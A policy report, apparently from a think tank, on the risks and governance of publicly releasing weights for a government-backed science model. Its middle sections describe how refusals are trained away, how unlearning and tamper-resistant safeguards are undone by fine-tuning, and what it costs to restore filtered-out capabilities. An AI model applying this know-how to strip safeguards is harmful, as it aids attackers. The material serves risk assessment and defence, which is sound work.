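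The Department of Energy says Genesis-Science-1 may train on Python, Fortran, C, C++, command-line tools and supercomputer job schedulers. A model that learns to read unfamiliar code, diagnose crashes and keep working after errors also gains skills an attacker could use, even though none of this material is about hacking. Arcee could filter out instructions for cyberattacks, but removing general software skills would defeat the model's purpose.

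*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives some idea of how quickly such skill reaches open models. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against earlier closed ones. The first test gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, including finding flaws in software and breaking weak cryptography. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier.

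In a longer test, the models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. From these results, AISI puts leading open models four to seven months behind the closed frontier. In internal tests, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

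The longer test is weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI used fewer simulated networks. These networks also lacked the active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms that would make a real attack harder. But the testers did little to optimise the open models, so a determined user could probably get somewhat better performance from them. The models' own safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

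The low price of some attacks makes the results more worrying. A long attack attempt cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude Opus. These attempts aren't equivalent, because DeepSeek's model got less far, but a cheap model can still be useful to an attacker with many possible targets.

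AISI cautions that its results apply only to cyber ability. A language model may match last winter's closed models at programming and remain much further behind in biology, or the reverse. The gap between open and closed models may also change quickly. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The July comparison can't show how soon open models will catch up with them.

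Cyberattacks are a particular concern for laboratories. In May 2020, several European supercomputing centres, including the Swiss centre that later trained Apertus, cut off outside access after security breaches. An intruder who understands schedulers and shared file systems could do more on such a machine than one who knows only ordinary office networks. Defenders could also use Genesis-Science-1 to search ageing laboratory programs for weaknesses, but an old research program may no longer have anyone to repair it.

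### When the danger is a wrong answer

A better model of distant galaxies is of little use to someone who wants to cause harm. Weather forecasts have military and commercial uses, but governments already publish them widely. In both fields, harm is more likely to come from someone trusting a mistaken result.

AI weather models can be accurate on ordinary days and still fail on the rare, most severe storms. In 2025, Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the training data of one such model. The retrained model could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately and underestimated their strength. It did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean. Because the worst storms make up a small part of the record, a high average score could hide dangerous errors in forecasting them.

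Forecasters can compare most predictions with the weather a few days later. In astrophysics, an error may last longer, but it usually wastes time and money rather than endangering lives. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe. Nobody had built anything that depended on the claim, and other scientists corrected it within a year because they could examine more data, attributing most of the signal to dust in our own galaxy.

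Engineering offers fewer chances to correct mistakes. The concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank off Norway in 1991, after a computer analysis underestimated the stress in part of the structure by about 47 per cent. No language model was involved, but an agent could make the same kind of mistake by choosing too coarse a grid and reporting a precise-looking result. The wrong sequences and reagents in Hong and colleagues' trial show that models can also mislead people who don't know enough to notice.

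This hazard applies to Genesis-Science-1's first areas. A wrong estimate of an alloy's strength might be used to design a turbine, and a faulty simulation of a power grid might make an unsafe plan look reliable. Engineers should check such results with a separate method and, where possible, a physical test before using them. Asking the model to check itself is less useful because it may repeat the mistake.

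With open weights, outsiders can run the model on difficult cases and find faults that its developer missed. But Arcee can't correct every downloaded copy, and laboratories may have fine-tuned the faulty version for their own work. DOE and Arcee could maintain a public list of known scientific errors, with checksums for the affected weights, so that laboratories can tell whether an old result needs checking.

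## Testing for misuse and limiting it before release

Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can no longer monitor its use, block the user or repair that copy. The weights still carry the behaviour that the developer trained into them, usually including a habit of refusing dangerous requests, but anyone can train that habit away. Hundreds of copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release in August 2025, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

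Testing the model exactly as released reveals little about what an attacker could do with it. The developer has to test the most dangerous model that someone could make from the weights.

### Worst-case fine-tuning

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b for harmful uses before the company released it. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

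The team first trained the model to stop refusing, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and general ability barely changed. For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house collections. They added exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, because early tests had shown that the model trailed human experts most at this task.

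For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed software. They gave it a browser for these too, but blocked websites that contained the solutions.

Finally, they compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, with those of the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

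| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
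| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Both failed without hints | Not compared |

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The cyber training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and it usually failed because it managed its time badly, used its tools incorrectly or stopped too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk discovery.

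According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

### How much the gpt-oss test can support

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, because the team did not retrain those models or give them the same tools. But the team may have underestimated what an attacker could get from gpt-oss. The team used fairly simple tools and small datasets, and did not retrain the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. Most of the biology tests were also harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

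Wallace and colleagues thank the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for feedback, but don't say what these reviewers criticised. Among public commentators, Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model by its own internal rules, without external oversight, and against a standard that keeps changing. SecureBio's part in the testing partly answers the objection about oversight, although OpenAI still set the thresholds and made the decision.

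A more serious problem is that the baseline for comparison can rise with each release. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model that scores three points higher on a hazardous test than the best open model before it. Each can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have raised the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this danger and recommend that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

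The cyber results also quickly became outdated. In 2025 the retrained gpt-oss could not complete any simulated network attack without hints. By July 2026 AISI had found an open-weight model that, without any hostile retraining, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on a 32-step attack. DOE can use OpenAI's method to test Genesis-Science-1, but it can't assume the result will be as reassuring.

Not all developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, according to Özcan and colleagues. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Mint (2026) reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because users can modify open weights, and that the company says the model passed release criteria derived from its own safety framework. Mint gives no test design or scores. Extra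 safety training may stop a casual user, but without test results from a retrained copy, outsiders can't judge how well it would hold up against an attacker.

Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

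The size of Genesis-Science-1 will not be much of a safeguard either. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, Muse Spark Open can run on two Mac Studio desktop computers. Those machines have at most a terabyte of memory between them, so the model must be stored at little more than one byte per weight. A trillion-weight model would also fit if it were compressed a little further.

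A good worst-case test of Genesis-Science-1 would start with cyberattacks, since programming is central to the model's purpose. The testers should remove its refusals, connect it to the best available agent software and give rival open models the same retraining. NNSA could run the nuclear tests with cleared staff. The testers should also repeat the tests on the Trinity model without the laboratories' material, to see whether DOE's contribution had increased the danger. These tests require a nearly finished model, so DOE and Arcee would have to leave time for them between the end of training and release.

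### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

If the retrained model proves too dangerous, the developer can try to remove the dangerous ability from the weights, a process called unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, trains small sets of additional weights to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text but push it in an unrelated direction on hazardous text, so that the model can no longer use the hazardous information.

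Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such a change last. The developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, claimed that their method, TAR, could withstand hundreds of fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights). They presented this as a marked improvement on safeguards that attackers could remove in a few steps.

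In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite two later studies in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. They conclude from the wider literature that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing methods. This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it, so an attacker only has to restore access.

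Both approaches also work poorly with a fully open release. A developer that publishes its intermediate checkpoints would give users copies from before the unlearning, which still have the ability. It would also give them the freshly pretrained model, which has not yet learned to refuse requests. The developer could withhold the late checkpoints, but then outsiders could not check that part of the training.

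### Filtering the training data

Data filtering avoids this difficulty because the model never learns the hazardous material, so every checkpoint lacks it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, tested how well this works for language models. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed without further review.
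2. A small classifier read the documents that contained at least two listed terms and estimated whether each was really hazardous. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled examples.

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training the model.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the blocklist had caught, which removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5 per cent of documents there.

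The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and the unfiltered model scored about 50. The filtered models did poorly on this test but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous topics, more than ten times as much as models protected by unlearning could resist.

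This is a substantial improvement, but 10,000 steps is a small job for a model of this size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on a single Nvidia H200 processor and cost about $50, if the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a model. The developer had spent roughly 2,900 processor-hours on the filtering alone.

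The same attack on Genesis-Science-1 would take about five times as much computation if the model used the same share of its weights for each token as Trinity Large does. Full fine-tuning would also need dozens of processors at once to hold a trillion weights and the optimiser state. These requirements would stop many individuals, but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

The second weakness is that a filtered model can still use hazardous information if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped against this, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. However, none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the missing information.

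This matters more for Genesis-Science-1 than for the models in the study, which answered single questions and had no training as agents. Arcee wants its model to open files, read manuals and work through unfamiliar material, and it will need to have memorised less as it gets better at this. In OpenAI's test, a browser accounted for much of the improvement in biology, which is consistent with this point.

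### What a filter removes by mistake

A filter can look very accurate and still discard mostly harmless documents. Imagine a training set of one billion documents, of which 0.01 per cent, or 100,000, are hazardous. A filter catches 99 per cent of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies whenever hazardous documents are rare:

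hazardous documents left = 1% × 100,000 = 1,000

harmless documents removed = 1% × 999,900,000 ≈ 10 million

About 99 per cent of everything the filter discarded was therefore harmless.

A second stage can recover much of this material. Suppose a classifier reviews the discarded documents and restores 95 per cent of the harmless ones, but also 2 per cent of the hazardous ones. The training data would then be missing only about 500,000 harmless documents, but the number of hazardous documents in it would rise from 1,000 to nearly 3,000. The developer has to decide which error is worse, and may decide differently for a note on laboratory safety than for a detailed account of a weapon.

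The average error rate also doesn't show which subjects lose the most documents. A filter for biological hazards rarely removes a recipe or a Fortran manual by mistake, but it may remove many papers on vaccines. If one million of the ten million harmless documents wrongly removed came from a collection of two million microbiology papers, the model would lose half of that collection, even though the filter's overall error rate was 1 per cent.

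Ordinary tests may miss such damage. O'Brien and colleagues report no loss of unrelated abilities, but that result doesn't show how much less useful the model would be to a virologist. WMDP-Bio covers topics such as viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver genes to patients, so a model that scores low on it can be safer but less useful for medicine. A science model needs separate tests in fields closely related to the filtered one, written by people who work in those fields.

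Strictly filtering out hazardous biology might only slightly reduce the usefulness of the first version of Genesis-Science-1, because biology is not among its initial areas. Filtering out cyber content would reduce it far more, because the model needs general programming skills.

### Viruses and biological models

Training data for biological models are easier to filter than text because they come with labels. A developer can look up the species a genome belongs to instead of interpreting a paragraph. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept viruses that infect bacteria. The New York Times (2026) reports that the developers were already thinking about the danger of AI-designed pathogens while training the Evo models.

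CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* counts the Evo models among only a handful of biological design tools with any such safeguard. The public version of ESM3, a protein model, also excludes many viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers judged its biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of those viruses infect humans. They may well be right, but they were assessing their own model.

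Two groups tested whether fine-tuning could make up for what Evo 2 had missed in training. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting related sequences it had not seen, but it was still weak at distinguishing concerning variants, scoring 0.6 on one test where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

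Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. Fine-tuning restored more of the model's ability on new viruses when they were closely related to the viruses used in fine-tuning. When the new species belonged to the same genus, a group of closely related species, the model predicted it about as well as familiar harmless DNA after less than one processor-hour of training. When it belonged to a different genus, much longer training helped only a little in one case and had no significant effect in another.

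Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after about 29 processor-hours. The new score was close to that of a protein model trained without a filter, but still poor.

The team obtained almost the same score without fine-tuning, by fitting a simple formula to the model's internal activity. This suggests that the model contained some relevant information despite the filter, perhaps because viruses share features with the organisms in its training data. However, the same procedure reached about two-thirds of that score on an ordinary language model not specifically trained on DNA. Much of the result may therefore have come from the measurements used to fit the formula. Wei and colleagues say that the abilities they found are still limited and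 not easy to exploit.

Neither study could establish how much capability the filter had removed, because nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison with smaller models, training the protein model ESM-2 from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

The filter mainly limited performance on viral proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered version but only 0.071 in the filtered version. On non-viral proteins, the two versions improved by almost exactly the same amount. Leaving out viruses therefore made the models very little worse for protein research outside virology.

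Fine-tuning on the missing proteins reversed most of the effect. The table gives the computation, in units of 10¹⁸ operations, needed to restore the model's general ability to predict viral proteins.

| Model size | Computation to restore the ability | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million weights | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million weights | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion weights | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

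The cost of restoring the ability rises faster than the size of the model. If the trend from the smallest to the largest of these three models continued, restoring it in a model with 300 billion weights would cost very roughly $10,000 to $70,000. That would deter some people, but it is far less than training such a model from scratch would cost. The extrapolation is weak because it rests on one type of model and a single training run for each set-up.

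Maiwald and colleagues measured predictions about viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Their cost figures also leave out the work of finding and preparing the data, although most of the relevant protein data are public.

These figures also leave out the skill an attacker needs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them, because anyone with open weights and public data can fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning has traditionally taken time and expertise, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could already run machine-learning experiments almost unaided, so a person may soon need much less expertise.

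### Removable modules

A filtered model is also less useful to people with a good reason to study the missing subject. DOE might want its nuclear engineers to have a model that the public should not have, but training two models with a trillion weights each would be expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) proposes a way to produce both a restricted model for release and a complete model for approved users from one training run. The developer adds separate modules to the network and directs what the model learns about each sensitive subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, into its own module. The developer can then delete a module before release and keep the complete model for approved users. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data. For five combinations of abilities,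 the method required a fifth as much training as building a separate filtered model for each.

The idea suits DOE because the tests covered virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. However, the largest model tested had only a two-hundredth as many weights as Genesis-Science-1 is meant to have. If deleting a module is equivalent to filtering, an attacker could presumably restore the ability by fine-tuning, much as with a filtered model. DOE should also not use a module for classified information, because some of it might end up in the shared part of the network.

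### Filtering, open data and graded access

A developer can filter its data and still publish the rest. The Evo 2 team released its training dataset along with the weights and code, so outsiders can confirm that the excluded viruses are missing. Openness and safety conflict more for a language model, because readers can't judge whether the filter removed too much without seeing documents that an attacker would also want. Publishing the classifier used for filtering has a similar drawback, because someone could use it to search for hazardous text.

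O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code so that others could study them. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code. This makes misuse harder, but another group would have to repeat the training to check the results. DOE could take a middle course by publishing the filter's rules and its error rates by field, and letting approved reviewers examine a random sample of the discarded documents.

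None of this stops an attacker from fine-tuning the model on data from elsewhere. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose controlling the most dangerous biological data at the source. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
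| 0 | Nothing of particular concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect humans |
| 4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known natural strains, in families that could cause human pandemics |

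Level 0 data would remain open to everyone, and controls would get stricter with each level above it. These controls might include identity checks, download limits and logs of who used the data. For the most sensitive data, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which they bring their code. They could take out approved results but not the data. Health researchers in Britain and the United States already use such systems for patient records, though not for training very large AI models.

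Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, because rapid sharing can save lives. The exception is sensible, but it would be hard to reverse after the outbreak.

The proposal focuses on newly created data, so it would not have prevented the fine-tuning experiments on Evo 2 and ESM-2, which used public sequences. It also assumes that a model needs closely related data to gain a dangerous ability, and the evidence is mixed. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models already predict how well viruses will survive and spread from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. But Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families had little effect on predictions about the others. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that controls should cover at least a whole genus, because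 a model can easily generalise from one species to its close relatives.

If the assumption holds, controlling the data could make it safer to publish weights, because an attacker would lack the material needed to restore the missing ability. But the proposal would also forbid removing a model's weights from the secure environment if the model was trained there on highly hazardous data. A DOE laboratory that produced such data could use it to train a model for approved researchers, but could not contribute the data to Genesis-Science-1.

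## Deciding whether and how to release the weights

Even with good test results, DOE and Arcee will have to choose who may have the weights of Genesis-Science-1, when, and on what terms. A developer has at least five options. In June 2026, the G7 digital ministers rejected the common view that the choice is simply between open and closed, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*.

### What each option permits

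| Option | Who can rerun old work on the same weights | Who can use it with data that must stay in-house | Who can retrain it | Can the developer stop a misuser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone | No |
| Staged release | Those admitted so far | Those admitted so far | Those admitted so far | Only before the last stage |
| Restrictive licence | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone, within the terms | Only by suing |
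| Managed access to the weights | Approved users | Approved users | Approved users, within the agreement | Partly, since a copy may survive |
| Hosted service only | Users, while the host keeps that version | Only the host | Users, as far as the host allows | Yes |

A staged release can end with the same public weights as a full release. OpenAI staged GPT-2 by size, publishing four versions during 2019, starting with the smallest. For Genesis-Science-1 it would make more sense to stage the release by user group, starting with laboratory staff, then adding vetted outside testers, and then everyone. Each stage is useful only if someone looks for problems during it and has the authority to cancel the next one.

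Many open-weight models come with special terms on commercial use, redistribution or deployment, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). For example, the licence for Amazon's Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights released on 1 December 2026, restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). Such a term can protect a developer's business, but a ban on weapons work is much weaker because the developer would have to identify an attacker before it could sue.

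Managed access depends on every recipient keeping the weights secure. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. If 50 institutions each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. Having approved users work with the weights on a laboratory's own computers is safer. The secure repository that the Department of Energy describes for the Genesis Mission's models and agents could be a starting point.

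A hosted service gives the developer the most control, and many users would hardly notice the difference from an open release. Few people could run a two-terabyte model themselves, so most would go through a hosting company anyway. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo. *Beyond Release* (2025) compares two open-weight and two closed language models and finds that all four raise similar practical questions, such as who supplies the computers.

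### The case for publishing and the case for waiting

Independent checking is probably the best reason to publish the weights. AISI didn't need the developers' permission to measure the hacking skills of Chinese models, and neither did the two research groups that tried to restore what Evo 2's developers had left out. A developer that controls access can turn critics away or change the model while they are testing it.

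Losing access to a model became a less theoretical concern on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter about export licences, ordering it to suspend foreign access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access to Fable returned on 1 July, as National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts. A foreign university that relied on either model would have had to stop work or switch to another, but it could have kept using a model whose weights it had downloaded.

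Supporters also expect public weights to spread the benefits more widely. The national-security site Just Security points out that most governments and universities will never be able to build a leading model, and that many will adapt open ones. It argues that if American developers stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models. In an open letter in August, Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights increase competition and make it harder for one supplier to lock customers in. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the outcome because it rents out the computers on which many customers run open models.

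The main argument against publishing weights is that it can't be undone, whereas a developer that withholds them can still publish later. Publishing also ends the developer's ability to monitor use and lets users remove the model's safeguards cheaply. Waiting therefore has some value whenever further testing might reveal a serious problem. Suppose three more months of testing would cost $5 million in delayed scientific work but had a 1 per cent chance of preventing $1 billion of damage. The expected saving would be $10 million, so the delay would be worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a pandemic or a large cyberattack. But a developer that releases on a fixed date is in effect assuming that waiting has almost no value.

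### Testing the marginal-risk argument

Developers of open models usually reply that similar models are already available. The risk that matters, on this view, is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer releases the model − expected harm if it doesn't

The argument is sound within limits, because withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on thousands of computers. For Genesis-Science-1, the natural comparisons now include Ergo and Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights according to Mint.

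Releasing a model's weights often matters because it gives attackers an ability sooner. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly put two Chinese models about six and eight months behind. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* treats a gap of about six months as useful protection, since it gives society time to spot a danger and prepare. Its author is neutral about open weights and doubts they are sustainable in the long term. If a new open model brought a dangerous ability forward by three months, defenders would lose half of those six months. The average gap is also a poor guide to a model trained on unusual material, which could be ahead of every other open model in one narrow field.

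The harder objection is that the baseline can rise with each release, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledged. DOE could avoid this by also comparing each model with the best open model available when it launched its open-models initiative, and by setting an absolute limit. Suppose the best open model at the launch in August 2026 scored 40 on a test of hazardous capabilities, the best one today scores 52 and Genesis-Science-1 scores 54. Genesis-Science-1 scores only 2 points higher than today's best open model, but 14 points higher than the best one in August. If the absolute limit were 60, a later model that scored 61 would need special justification even if a rival had already reached 60.

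If two companies are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can excuse its own release by truthfully saying that holding back alone would change nothing, even though they could agree to hold back together. This excuse is weaker for DOE than for a small company, because DOE can bring developers together. FedScoop reports that about 70 organisations participate in the Genesis Mission Consortium.

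The baseline might also stop rising. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on advanced AI models, with thresholds that include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights and a place in the world's top ten. Exporters must already register transfers of the listed technologies, although ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If Chinese developers started to withhold their best weights, an American developer might no longer be able to point to an equally capable Chinese model.

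The benefits of release, like the risks, should be judged against what is already available. Meta and Amazon have released large open models since July, when Arcee could fairly argue that the United States had few capable ones, so Genesis-Science-1 would now add less to the domestic supply. Evidence that the laboratories' material had made it better at science would be a stronger reason to publish it.

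### Who decides for Genesis-Science-1

Arcee AI lists "evaluation and release" among its tasks. DOE reviews the laboratories' material and governs the five-gate review of contributions, but neither process covers the finished weights. As of 4 December 2026, DOE and Arcee had not announced a licence, what level of dangerous ability would stop the release, or who will approve it.

In a statement from the Department of Energy (DOE), Gil calls the model "answerable to the scientists who do" the laboratories' work. But DOE and Arcee have not announced that those scientists can block a release on safety grounds.

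Neither partner is neutral about the release, since Arcee sells open models and has promised this one by the end of the year, and the Genesis Mission's leaders have publicly backed it. It would be better for Arcee to run the misuse tests and a laboratory team to repeat the most important ones. NNSA should be able to veto the release over nuclear risks. A named DOE official outside the mission's leadership could then decide, using limits DOE had set before seeing the results, and publish the reasons without any hazardous detail. This would take longer and might delay the release, but it would be clear who had accepted the risk.

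It is much less clear who would pay if the model caused harm. Open licences usually disclaim responsibility for what users do. People can sue the federal government for some kinds of negligence, but the law protects many decisions that involve policy judgement, and publishing a model could easily be one. So DOE would probably answer mainly to Congress and its own inspector general, and both would need a written decision to examine.

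### Rules on open weights

Federal policy has favoured open weights under both recent administrations. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor the risks of powerful open models and be ready to act, but not restrict their weights yet. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced export controls on certain closed model weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The controls excluded weights that a developer had made public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Commerce Department never enforced the controls and formally rescinded them in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

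President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in supporting open models, encouraging them as a national asset and leaving the decision to publish weights to the developer. That principle is less helpful for Genesis-Science-1, which the government is helping to build.

Federal testing has since become more formal, but it remains voluntary. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order rules out mandatory licensing (the National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation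 and Risk*, 2026).

Open models are apparently exempt even from this testing programme. Officials told leading companies in August that it would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reports that the exemption applies to lower-cost open models in general, so it appears not to be limited to Chinese ones. The White House finalised the testing framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

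The exemption makes some practical sense because Chinese developers might ignore a voluntary American test, and a test that only American developers took could put them at a disadvantage. But testing before release is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. DOE can make testing a condition of its partnership with Arcee without waiting for a rule. CAISI already has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, and DOE could ask it to test Genesis-Science-1 too.

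Much of the debate in Washington concerns which foreign models Americans may use. In November, officials were considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such a rule would increase demand for American open models but would not make any of them safer to publish.

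The table shows who the main rules are likely to cover. Universities and companies run 16 of DOE's 17 laboratories under contract, so the table lists these contractors separately from Arcee.

| Rule | What triggers it | Arcee | A laboratory contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pre-release testing | A classified level of cyber ability, with open models reportedly exempt | Only if it volunteers | Only if it volunteers |
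| White House accord of September 2026 | Signing it | Not among the six signatories | Not among the six signatories |
| California's frontier AI law | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar thresholds | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Offering such a model in the EU | Yes, with lighter duties if the licence is open | Only if it is the model's provider |
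| EU AI Act, rules for systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Probably not | Probably not |
| Nuclear-information and export rules | The content of the material | Yes | Yes |

The signatories of the accord, which include Meta and OpenAI, promised internal controls and outside audits, but it has no legal force.

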